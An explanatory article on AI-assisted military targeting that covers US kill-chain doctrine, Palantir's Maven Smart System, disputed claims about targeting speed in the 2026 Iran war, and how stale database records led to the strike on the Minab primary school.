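# Speed and trust in AI-assisted kill chains: what certifying the data, software and systems would require

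## What is an AI-assisted kill chain?

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, strikes it and checks the result. In an AI-assisted kill chain, software trained on data does part of the work, such as spotting vehicles in drone video or proposing which aircraft could reach them, while a person gives the order to strike. US commands relied on such software in the 2026 war with Iran, in which a strike hit a school in Minab on 28 February.

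### The six steps

US doctrine divides the chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains each one. Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher leaves its shelter during a war.

Finding means detecting a possible target, such as a long vehicle that a drone films on a side road. Doctrine calls this an "emerging target", which needs a closer look. To fix the target, staff turn more sensors on the vehicle and compare the results with other intelligence to determine whether it is a launcher or a timber lorry, and exactly where it is. They also estimate how long it will stay within reach. Tracking means keeping sensors on it. If the vehicle drives into a tunnel and the observers lose it, they have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well.

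The fourth step, also named "target", requires much of the judgment. Staff check a strike on the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that say when forces may use force) and the no-strike list. They estimate the damage to anything nearby, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Because it has so many requirements, this can be the longest of the six steps. In the fifth step, engage, the force confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the crew, who carry it out. In the last step, assess, sensors observe the site again to help determine whether the strike had its intended effect and whether the commander should order another.

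The steps can overlap. An armed drone can find and fix a target almost at once, and doctrine encourages staff to begin the paperwork for the fourth step while others are still tracking the target.

### Prepared lists and sudden targets

The launcher is a case for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear or become urgent during operations. Deliberate targeting works from lists normally prepared 72 to 96 hours ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) distinguishes the two by timing, regardless of the type of target. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed sites and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can schedule most mobile targets too.

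Both kinds of targeting go through the same steps, but dynamic targeting may have to finish them in minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence in either case but acknowledge that staff may know less detail about a dynamic target when they strike it. The U.S. Air Force says a compressed decision cycle brings more risk because people lack the time to coordinate. It lists friendly fire, harm to civilians and munitions poorly suited to the target among the dangers, and weighs them against the risk of letting the target escape.

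Deliberate targeting allows more time, but its information is not necessarily more current. Analysts collect what they know about a site in an electronic target folder. Target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, is optional under the 2018 joint doctrine. A commander requests it for targets that are at high risk of being mischaracterised or that may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting every target would overstretch the intelligence agencies and take attention from the risky cases. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' assessment. When a planned strike is due, the force goes through the six steps again, but only to confirm decisions it has already made. An old error in the folder can therefore go uncorrected unless someone examines the site again.

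### What AI does at each step

Much of the public evidence concerns one platform, the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. The fullest description, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on demonstrations, interviews in a recent book and unpublished Palantir documents.

At the find step, computer-vision models (software trained on labelled pictures) scan drone video and satellite images. For the launcher, a model would draw a box around the truck and attach a label, which an analyst would then confirm or reject. At the fix step, the platform brings radar, intercepted signals, video and documents together on one map. Previously, staff carried printouts between terminals. Vision models can keep following an object after detecting it. Large language models, AI that reads and writes text, can take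 in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time, according to a former technology chief of the programme cited by CSIS.

In the target step, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the launcher. The operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Language models can suggest courses of action, and vendors advertise that they can also write briefings and draft reports. AI does least in the engage step, where a person uses the platform to send the order. Afterwards, the operator watches the result through the same sensor feeds.

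These tools fail in different ways. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another, and that people debating these systems should name the one they mean. A detector that confuses lorries with launchers and a language model that misreads a report need separate tests, even where their outputs appear on the same screen.

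### The Maven Smart System

The parent programme, Project Maven, began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google worked on it first and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then became the main industry partner. "Maven" still refers to more than the platform. For instance, the programme also develops automatic target recognition, and the platform displays the detections.

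US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024, according to a book that CSIS cites, and the number has since grown. The sources include satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes an operator's screen where yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The operator can select a target, pick a weapon and order the strike without leaving the platform.

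The language models came from Anthropic, whose Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks. That arrangement broke down in early 2026, when Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of Claude, including in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their military products. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of these companies' models, if any, would be used in Maven.

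*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official. The users work in the Joint Staff, the regional and functional commands and the intelligence agencies, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Maven is also moving into logistics, readiness and budgeting, so an error in its data can now affect work well beyond targeting.

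Responsibility for Maven has moved several times. It began with the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the platform's licences and ran its text functions. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the whole platform moved to the Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days, gave future contracting to the Army and told the department to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, first made the order public. A programme of record is an approved acquisition with its own budget line, so the change gives Maven stable, long-term funding. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described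 the transition as an instruction and did not say it was complete.

On 13 November 2026 the CDAO was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and it continues to support Maven (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* attributes the change to a September presidential order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". "SI" in recent US documents therefore refers to the same technology as "AI".

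### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is an AI decision support system, which means it uses AI to gather and interpret information and recommend actions, while a person formally decides. Armed forces have used decision support software since the 1970s. Early versions followed rules that experts wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has activated it. The Pentagon has a separate directive for such weapons. Some munitions fall in between, because a person chooses the target but the weapon completes the attack alone if it loses its radio link.

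US officials describe Maven as a system that assists human decision-makers. Humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said in a March 2026 statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Palantir likewise says that people select and approve the targets.

That describes who decides, but not how much of the preceding work any human has seen. According to Tom's Hardware, the head of the geospatial agency said in March 2026 that by June Maven would begin sending commands intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with no human involvement in that particular product. An officer could then follow the rules fully and still approve a strike based on material that no analyst had read.

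### Four properties behind the word "reliable"

A military database might list a warehouse as an ammunition store even though its owner sold it to a food wholesaler two years ago.

A vision model processes a new satellite picture and correctly labels a warehouse with lorries at the loading bays. A model's accuracy is the share of cases in which it gives the right answer on a defined task, here recognising buildings and vehicles. The picture doesn't show what is in the boxes, and the database entry is false. The truth of the record is separate from the model's accuracy and depends on whether the entry matches the world on the day someone uses it. A better detector would not correct the entry, and might make it seem more credible, since the new picture appears to agree with the old description.

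Getting the right record can be hard. CSET examined two other military processes, ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties, and found that individual units held much of the necessary data, often in slides or home-made spreadsheets. Access to data, more than writing software, was the main obstacle to using AI in these processes.

Software security concerns whether an outsider can read, alter or disable the system. Nobody has broken into the warehouse database, but even a well-protected database can return false entries. Security still affects whether the data is accurate, because an intruder can change a true entry to a false one.

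The human decision must also be sound, which requires relevant information, time to weigh it and the authority to refuse. An officer may follow every step of the procedure and still lack a crucial fact, or have it on the screen but no time to read it. The officer can also catch errors elsewhere in the chain. For example, an officer who asks when anyone last checked the database entry may stop a strike that the detector and the database would both have supported.

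### Certification, testing and authorisation

A test produces evidence about one of these properties. For example, engineers might run a detector on several thousand labelled pictures that were not in its training data and count its errors. Certification is a formal statement, backed by such evidence, that a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Tests on desert images taken in clear daylight do not show that a detector will work in a smoke-covered city. Certification also applies to a particular version of the system, so if Palantir replaces Claude with another company's model, results obtained with Claude do not automatically apply to the new model.

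Targeting already uses certification for one narrow task. Under joint doctrine, a certified analyst measures the three-dimensional coordinates of a precise aimpoint. This supports confidence in where the weapon should land, but it would not have shown that the warehouse had changed hands.

An authorisation to operate is an official's decision to accept the security risk of running a system on a military network. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports Stanley as saying that such approvals can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon is reviewing the process to speed it up. The authorisation addresses one of the four properties, the security of the software. Claude's accreditation for classified environments similarly concerned the protection of secret data and did not measure how well the model interprets intelligence.

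Maven saves some time without reducing safety. According to Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, analysts used to spend most of their working hours collecting data from separate systems, and ending this manual work removes no checks. CSIS goes further, claiming that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment. It infers this from an interface that lets people validate the AI's labels, but gives no error rates. In its doctrine, the Air Force expects risk to grow as the decision cycle shrinks.

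## How much time does AI save, and what is the time worth?

Published figures on the speed of AI-assisted targeting may count targets suggested by software or an analyst, targets approved by an officer with that authority, or targets struck by a weapon. A force may suggest thousands of targets in a day, approve hundreds and strike fewer still, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it counts.

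### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The most widely repeated figure is about staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many consider the larger cell the most efficient in US military history.

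The 2003 cell worked in a war, while the exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco compares the two cells without giving a count of targets or a time per target. The figure of 20 also covers only the cell, although at least 21 companies helped to build the system and their developers took part in the exercises alongside the soldiers. The date is uncertain too, since *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) places the result in 2022 and CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

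If the comparison holds, the corps did the same work with about a hundredth of the staff. This large saving in labour does not mean that the corps struck targets a hundred times faster.

### Targets per hour and per day

In 2024 a targeting officer told Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, that he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. These figures are one officer's estimate of his own approval rate, and they work out to 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

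The figure of 1,000 an hour refers to decisions in one source and recommendations in another. Probasco writes that army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour. A decision to dismiss a target counts too, so a unit that rejected 990 suggestions and attacked ten would meet the goal. Tom's Hardware reports a claim by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

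Some of the targets AI suggests are not meant for a strike. Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's top officer for digital transformation, told the Wall Street Journal that the number of targets one can "nominate" with AI is "just skyrocketing", according to The Decoder. His example was searching the sea for tankers that transfer fuel illegally.

Daily figures are just as mixed. Manson says in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. CSIS traces the fivefold gain to an anonymous official of the geospatial agency in Manson's book *Project Maven*. The official credited computer vision with an earlier tenfold gain. Neither account describes a test that measured these gains, and "process" could mean anything from reading a report about a site to preparing a strike on it. *AI and the Risks of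 Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) mentions the 5,000 figure right after a count of strikes, so a reader could easily mistake it for a number of strikes.

### The Iran campaign

Central Command says it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, as Manson recounts in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Accounts differ on Maven's role. CSIS writes that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000, and Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* says it helped pick and prioritise the targets.

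*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026; also carried by Air Force Times) describes a smaller role for the software, citing the Washington Post. According to the Post, the software generated hundreds of coordinates on a day when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, so at least some of the target coordinates must have come from elsewhere, presumably from lists planners had prepared before the war. Manson herself cautions that the day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". A large air force with prepared lists can strike many sites on the first day of a war without much help from software.

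Comparisons with earlier wars also conflict. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Only the second comparison uses a real campaign as its baseline. If it is roughly right, US forces were already striking several hundred targets a day in 2003, so the daily number cannot have grown tenfold since then. Even so, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the United States had not carried out precision strikes this fast in its modern history.

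The pace later fell. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding) reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Given the first day's total, these figures imply about 450 a day from day 2 to day 11 and about 280 a day after that. The averages are rough because the sources mix strikes with targets, and one target may take several strikes.

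Classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign, according to Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425 percent. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use produced in the war.

If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, its capacity was about five times what the busiest day of the war required. Something else must have limited the number of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions, the number of targets worth hitting, or a political decision.

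### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one target takes to go through the chain, and throughput is the number of targets that go through in a given period. A second team of analysts can double throughput without changing latency.

The most precise latency figure also comes from Scarlet Dragon. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in the open in a commercial satellite image. The system passed the details to a Marine missile unit, which struck the tank. Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps says in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in that exercise and less than one minute by August 2024.

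That is a real improvement, but from a weak starting point. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. The 743 minutes may therefore reflect a struggling prototype more than how the Army normally passed targets. Army Times also gives no time for the whole sequence from detection to impact.

Admiral Cooper said that AI turns "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", but he did not say which processes he meant. An expert told CBS News that AI had cut the time for an operation from days to hours. Both claims can be true, because a search that now takes seconds is only one part of an operation.

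To see how much the other parts matter, suppose a missile launcher has stopped on a side road and will drive away in 60 minutes. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find the launcher in drone video | 15 | 2 |
| Confirm what and where it is | 20 | 10 |
| Pass the details to the unit that will strike | 12 | 1 |
| Check the strike, choose a weapon, approve | 25 | 25 |
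| Fly to the launcher | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **92** | **58** |

AI saves 34 minutes, so the aircraft arrives two minutes before the launcher leaves. Speeding up the first three tasks further would save little more time. Even if software completed them instantly, the total would still be 45 minutes, because approval and flight take as long as before. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

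Now suppose the nearest aircraft is 40 minutes away. The total with AI becomes 78 minutes and the launcher escapes, as it would have without AI. The 34 minutes saved do not change the outcome for this target. Keeping a drone in the air five minutes from the road would take 15 minutes off the original total without any new software.

Throughput has bottlenecks too. Imagine that each hour software suggests 200 targets, staff approve 20, aircraft strike 12 and analysts assess the damage after five of the strikes. If the software suggested 400, the force would still strike 12. After ten hours, 80 approved targets would be waiting for an aircraft, and a newly approved one at the back of the queue would wait six hours and 40 minutes. Speeding up the early steps can therefore mean that targets are struck on older intelligence, unless someone checks them again.

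Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour planning cycle for daily air sorties, during which staff develop targets, match weapons to them, allocate aircraft and issue orders. Detecting a target in seconds does not make a planned sortie leave earlier if the cycle still takes 72 hours. They argue that AI could shorten the cycle, though the tool they propose does not yet exist.

### The Pentagon's plan to redesign the work

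Besides speeding up individual steps, the Pentagon wants to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the US services and their allies. In his March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Feinberg called for making AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the department's strategy for doing this. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes this aim as linking sensors and shooters. CSIS reports that the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

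The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy adds pressure to adopt the technology. RUSI reports that exercises without AI face a review by the department's cost directors. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release and created a board that can waive some testing requirements. It also set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. In August they wrote that the department had missed the deadline and had not reported the projects' status.

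CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its effort to connect sensors and weapons, and had yet to set concrete goals and track progress towards them. Without such goals, it is hard to tell whether a redesigned kill chain works better than the old one or just handles more targets.

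### Where speed has military value

Speed is most valuable against targets that move. In the launcher example, a few minutes made the difference between hitting the launcher and finding the road empty. In Harding's article, Dr Thomas Withington of RUSI, a London defence think tank, makes a similar argument about targeting people. AI can quickly pick out a person's phone and other electronic signals, which used to take intelligence agencies a lot of time. A force usually has only a limited time to strike someone it is tracking.

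Missile defence leaves even less time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that since the 1980s the US Patriot and Aegis systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activate that mode. The defending force has only moments to respond, and the people it is protecting may die if it waits. This urgency is a strong argument for automating air defence, but not for automating an attack on a building that could be struck a day later.

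Opponents are speeding up as well. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US formations must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems" and "tracked in real time" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). According to a CSIS analysis cited by SoylentNews, Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems and feed the data they collect into AI platforms. The US averaged about 340 a day in Iran, although with different weapons and against different kinds of target. If an enemy can find and strike a missile battery within minutes, a slower force may lose the battery before it fires.

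Smaller staffs may also be safer. A headquarters of 2,000 people needs buildings or tents, vehicles and radio links, all of which an enemy can detect. Twenty people can disperse and move more easily. But they depend heavily on their network, and Caine also expects enemies to jam US forces "across the spectrum". A small cell that loses its data feeds may not have enough people to do the work by hand.

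Some of AI's value comes from doing work that nobody would otherwise do. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Software that flags a few hundred of those pictures lets analysts see launchers they would have missed.

A commander can also use the saved time to be more careful. In the launcher example, a force with a drone five minutes away would have 17 minutes to spare, enough for another look at the road. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues in Breaking Defense that people and machines can reduce errors by catching each other's mistakes. But commanders may not use the time that way. Noah Sylvia of RUSI told Harding that the faster tempo in Iran put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

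### What automation has done in Ukraine

Livingstone interviewed Ukrainian drone makers whose semi-autonomous weapons are in use at the front. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where vehicles and troops are in the open.

Aero Center wants more autonomy in its drones and less work for their operators. But like every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone, it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk says this is to protect civilians.

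This testimony from manufacturers is not backed by published trials, and Matviyuk's estimate may not apply to other companies' drones. However, the manufacturers have watched their products fail in combat and have little commercial reason to understate how well they work. Their testimony concerns small drones at the front, which have a different job from a platform like Maven, but the same difficulty affects the early steps of any kill chain. Fast software saves little time when the enemy has hidden the target, because people have to search for it by other means.

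Visibility also mattered in the US exercises. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve it, which was possible because Scarlet Dragon gave them access to engineers and ran on a 90-day development and testing cycle. A unit at war might have to go back to manual searches while it waited for an update.

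Livingstone suggests that Iran's fixed military installations fit Matviyuk's description of targets in the open, since they are far less concealed than most positions in Ukraine. Automated detection should therefore work better on them. But a force also has time to examine fixed installations.

### Where speed adds little

The White House count includes 1,450 industrial targets. Factories do not move, so striking one tomorrow usually achieves about as much as striking it today. Delay matters more for some fixed targets, such as an air defence site that threatens aircraft already on their way or a warehouse that the enemy is emptying. The count also includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets, some of which can move. The public figures do not separate fixed sites from mobile ones, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the 13,000 targets required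 a fast decision.

More broadly, Klare reports that US officials value rapid selection and reselection of all these targets because continuous strikes keep Iran from rebuilding its forces. This justifies a high tempo across a campaign, but a force can sustain that tempo and still take an extra hour before striking a particular factory if other targets are ready in the meantime.

Munitions supply also limits the value of faster targeting. When missiles are scarce, choosing the right targets matters more than finding more of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster targeting will make artillery units run out of ammunition quickly unless the Army also speeds up resupply. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to Stanley, the Iran war highlighted the department's need for a better view of its munitions stocks, and Croxton reports that the war showed a need to plan operations against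 a 90-day picture.

Checking the results of strikes also takes time. Klare writes that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, but someone must first obtain the reports. That may mean waiting for smoke to clear or for a drone or satellite to pass over again, and a hole in a roof may reveal little about the machinery below. If strikes outpace assessments, commanders have to wait or order more strikes without knowing what the earlier ones achieved. In the throughput example, 70 struck sites would still await assessment after ten hours, and a second missile fired at each might destroy something important or just hit rubble.

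Strike counts are also a poor measure of success because they include strikes on the wrong buildings. The White House said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that the New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities. RUSI warns against letting operational efficiency and tactical impact replace "deliberate, lawful strategy". Judging what the speed achieved in Iran would require knowing how many launchers US forces hit before the launchers moved, how many strikes had to be repeated, and how much of Iran's ability to fight remained afterwards.

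## What does the Minab school strike show about data and speed?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. US records still listed it as a military site.

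The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. The public knows of them mainly through officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, and some of the officials may have had reasons to blame another office, their superiors or the software.

### The strike and the death toll

Two missiles hit the two-storey school and its grounds, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The attack killed more children than any other American targeting error this century. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes three strikes, the last of which probably landed nearby. It also gives evidence that the United States carried them out. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the Guard's naval facility next door on the same day, and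 the United States is the only country in the war known to operate that missile.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame. Bloomberg's sources say that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American.

Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead. Amnesty International counts 156 people, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In March, Reuters (2026) cited Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva as saying that 150 students had been killed. Amnesty's figures imply 36 adult deaths, while state media count 14, so the two sources must differ in whom they include as well as in how many victims they have identified.

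Accounts also differ on what the planners thought they were attacking. Aydogan (2026), summarising CNN, describes a strike that relied on old data about its target, the Guard facility beside the school. Bloomberg's sources say that the school site itself, still classified as a Guard facility, was on the list of recommended targets for the first day. In Bloomberg's version, the missiles hit the site the planners had chosen, so a more accurate weapon would not have saved the school.

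### A school under a military label

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), summarising CNN's findings, reports that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. A satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard. The school also had a website. Some of its pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from the town, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

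At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes. An earlier Bloomberg report, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times), says the analyst entered a remark about them in a digital tool in 2019. That tool was not linked to the authoritative database, which holds the official description of each site, and the remark never reached commanders. The New York Times had reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. It is unclear whether the written remark called the building a school or only recorded construction work, which a later reader could more easily have overlooked.

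Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target, and asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what happens after they do. Without such a procedure, repeated reviews can make a record look better supported than it is, because each reviewer sees that earlier ones approved it.

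Old pictures explain only part of this. According to the New York Times, targeting staff used imagery that was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence, the separate entrance and the playground had all appeared. The staff may have had poorer images than the commercial ones journalists examined later. But if the quality was similar, their images already showed these changes, and someone needed to check them to see whether the military label was still correct.

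### MIDB and MARS

The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for the authoritative database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and people often update it by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" and judged it "unable to meet current needs".

Six years later the military still depends on MIDB. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed a non-public targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that describes MIDB as the baseline source on installations, forces and population centres. According to the Los Angeles Times, the doctrine also makes it the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. This weakens the no-strike list as a safeguard against mislabelled sites. If MIDB lists a school as a naval facility, the school is unlikely to be on the no-strike list, so checking that list is unlikely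 to reveal the mistake.

The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which automates more of the work. Both systems are in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule. At least two other systems in which analysts record remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to the authoritative database. The Minab remark was therefore lost through a lack of connection between systems, which affected other sites too.

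MARS might not have closed that gap. According to Harici, both databases already showed that their information about targets in Iran needed updating before use. Automation can mark a record as old without finding out what is now on the site. To find that out, the system would have needed the analyst's remark or a fresh look at the building. It would then have needed a rule for changing the label.

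Keeping such records current takes a lot of labour. In the mid-2010s, data on some sites in Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. A similar effort for several thousand targets in North Korea began in 2017 and took more than a year, even with additional satellite coverage. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field. He said he could barely find people for the work as early as 2017.

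### The days before the war

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming air assault, and Central Command looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy was a high priority. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the collapse of negotiations shortly before the war left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

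Analysts did not have time to update every record, so they started with mobile targets and sites that directly threatened US forces, and gave fixed facilities lower priority. This order was sensible because information about a mobile launcher goes out of date far sooner than information about a building. But the fixed sites stayed on the strike list even though nobody had updated their records. The record for the Guard facility next to the school was more than ten years old.

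According to CNN's sources, the databases displayed alerts when certain records needed fresh verification, and a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Two sources in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that senior commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

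Officials in Bloomberg's account, by contrast, say that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage of review. Both accounts could be true if later reviewers never saw the warnings, or saw so many that they stopped paying attention. Aydogan reports that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was over ten years old. If the databases flagged most of those records, an officer could not have told from a warning alone which site had become a school.

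Commanders could also have asked for target vetting, which the revised doctrine still treats as optional. Vetting would have covered any new imagery and any disagreements about what a site was, the two kinds of information that mattered in Minab. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be "unthinkable". The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command started the vetting process.

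Even without formal vetting, staff were supposed to check old data. The New York Times (2026) reports that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's targeting data is older, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. This instruction addressed the Minab problem almost exactly. No public account explains who should have done this check for the school, or whether anyone tried.

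The final safeguard was a review by specialists in civilian harm. The Biden administration had built up teams of these specialists after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth then cut the teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten to one. The Los Angeles Times reports that none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials could not tell whether a review would have caught the error, but it would have included mapping the civilian surroundings.

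### Human error or too much trust in AI?

Early speculation about the strike focused on Claude, the language model in Maven. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that sources including former military officials instead blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists over many years. The Guard compound was probably a deliberate target from such a list, so nobody needed AI to find it.

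Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel and take in far more public information than a team of analysts. He adds that an internet search might have prevented the disaster, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. According to his sources, human reviewers would have looked at the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike and sent any anomaly to computer-vision software. That arrangement helps only if a person first notices something odd, and a reviewer with an old picture and an old label had little reason to request a closer look.

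His argument describes what AI could have done if someone had given it that task. Central Command already had Maven, but the school stayed on the list. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some of the command's staff had expected the platform to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which the officials saw as relying too much on AI. It is unclear where that expectation came from. Palantir responded that the quality of the data and the task of spotting flaws in the intelligence are not its responsibility. It also denied that any evidence points to a failure of its software.

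Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They also said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides. Palantir has employees at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, so the misunderstanding there should have been easy to clear up by asking them what Maven checked and telling the targeting staff the answer.

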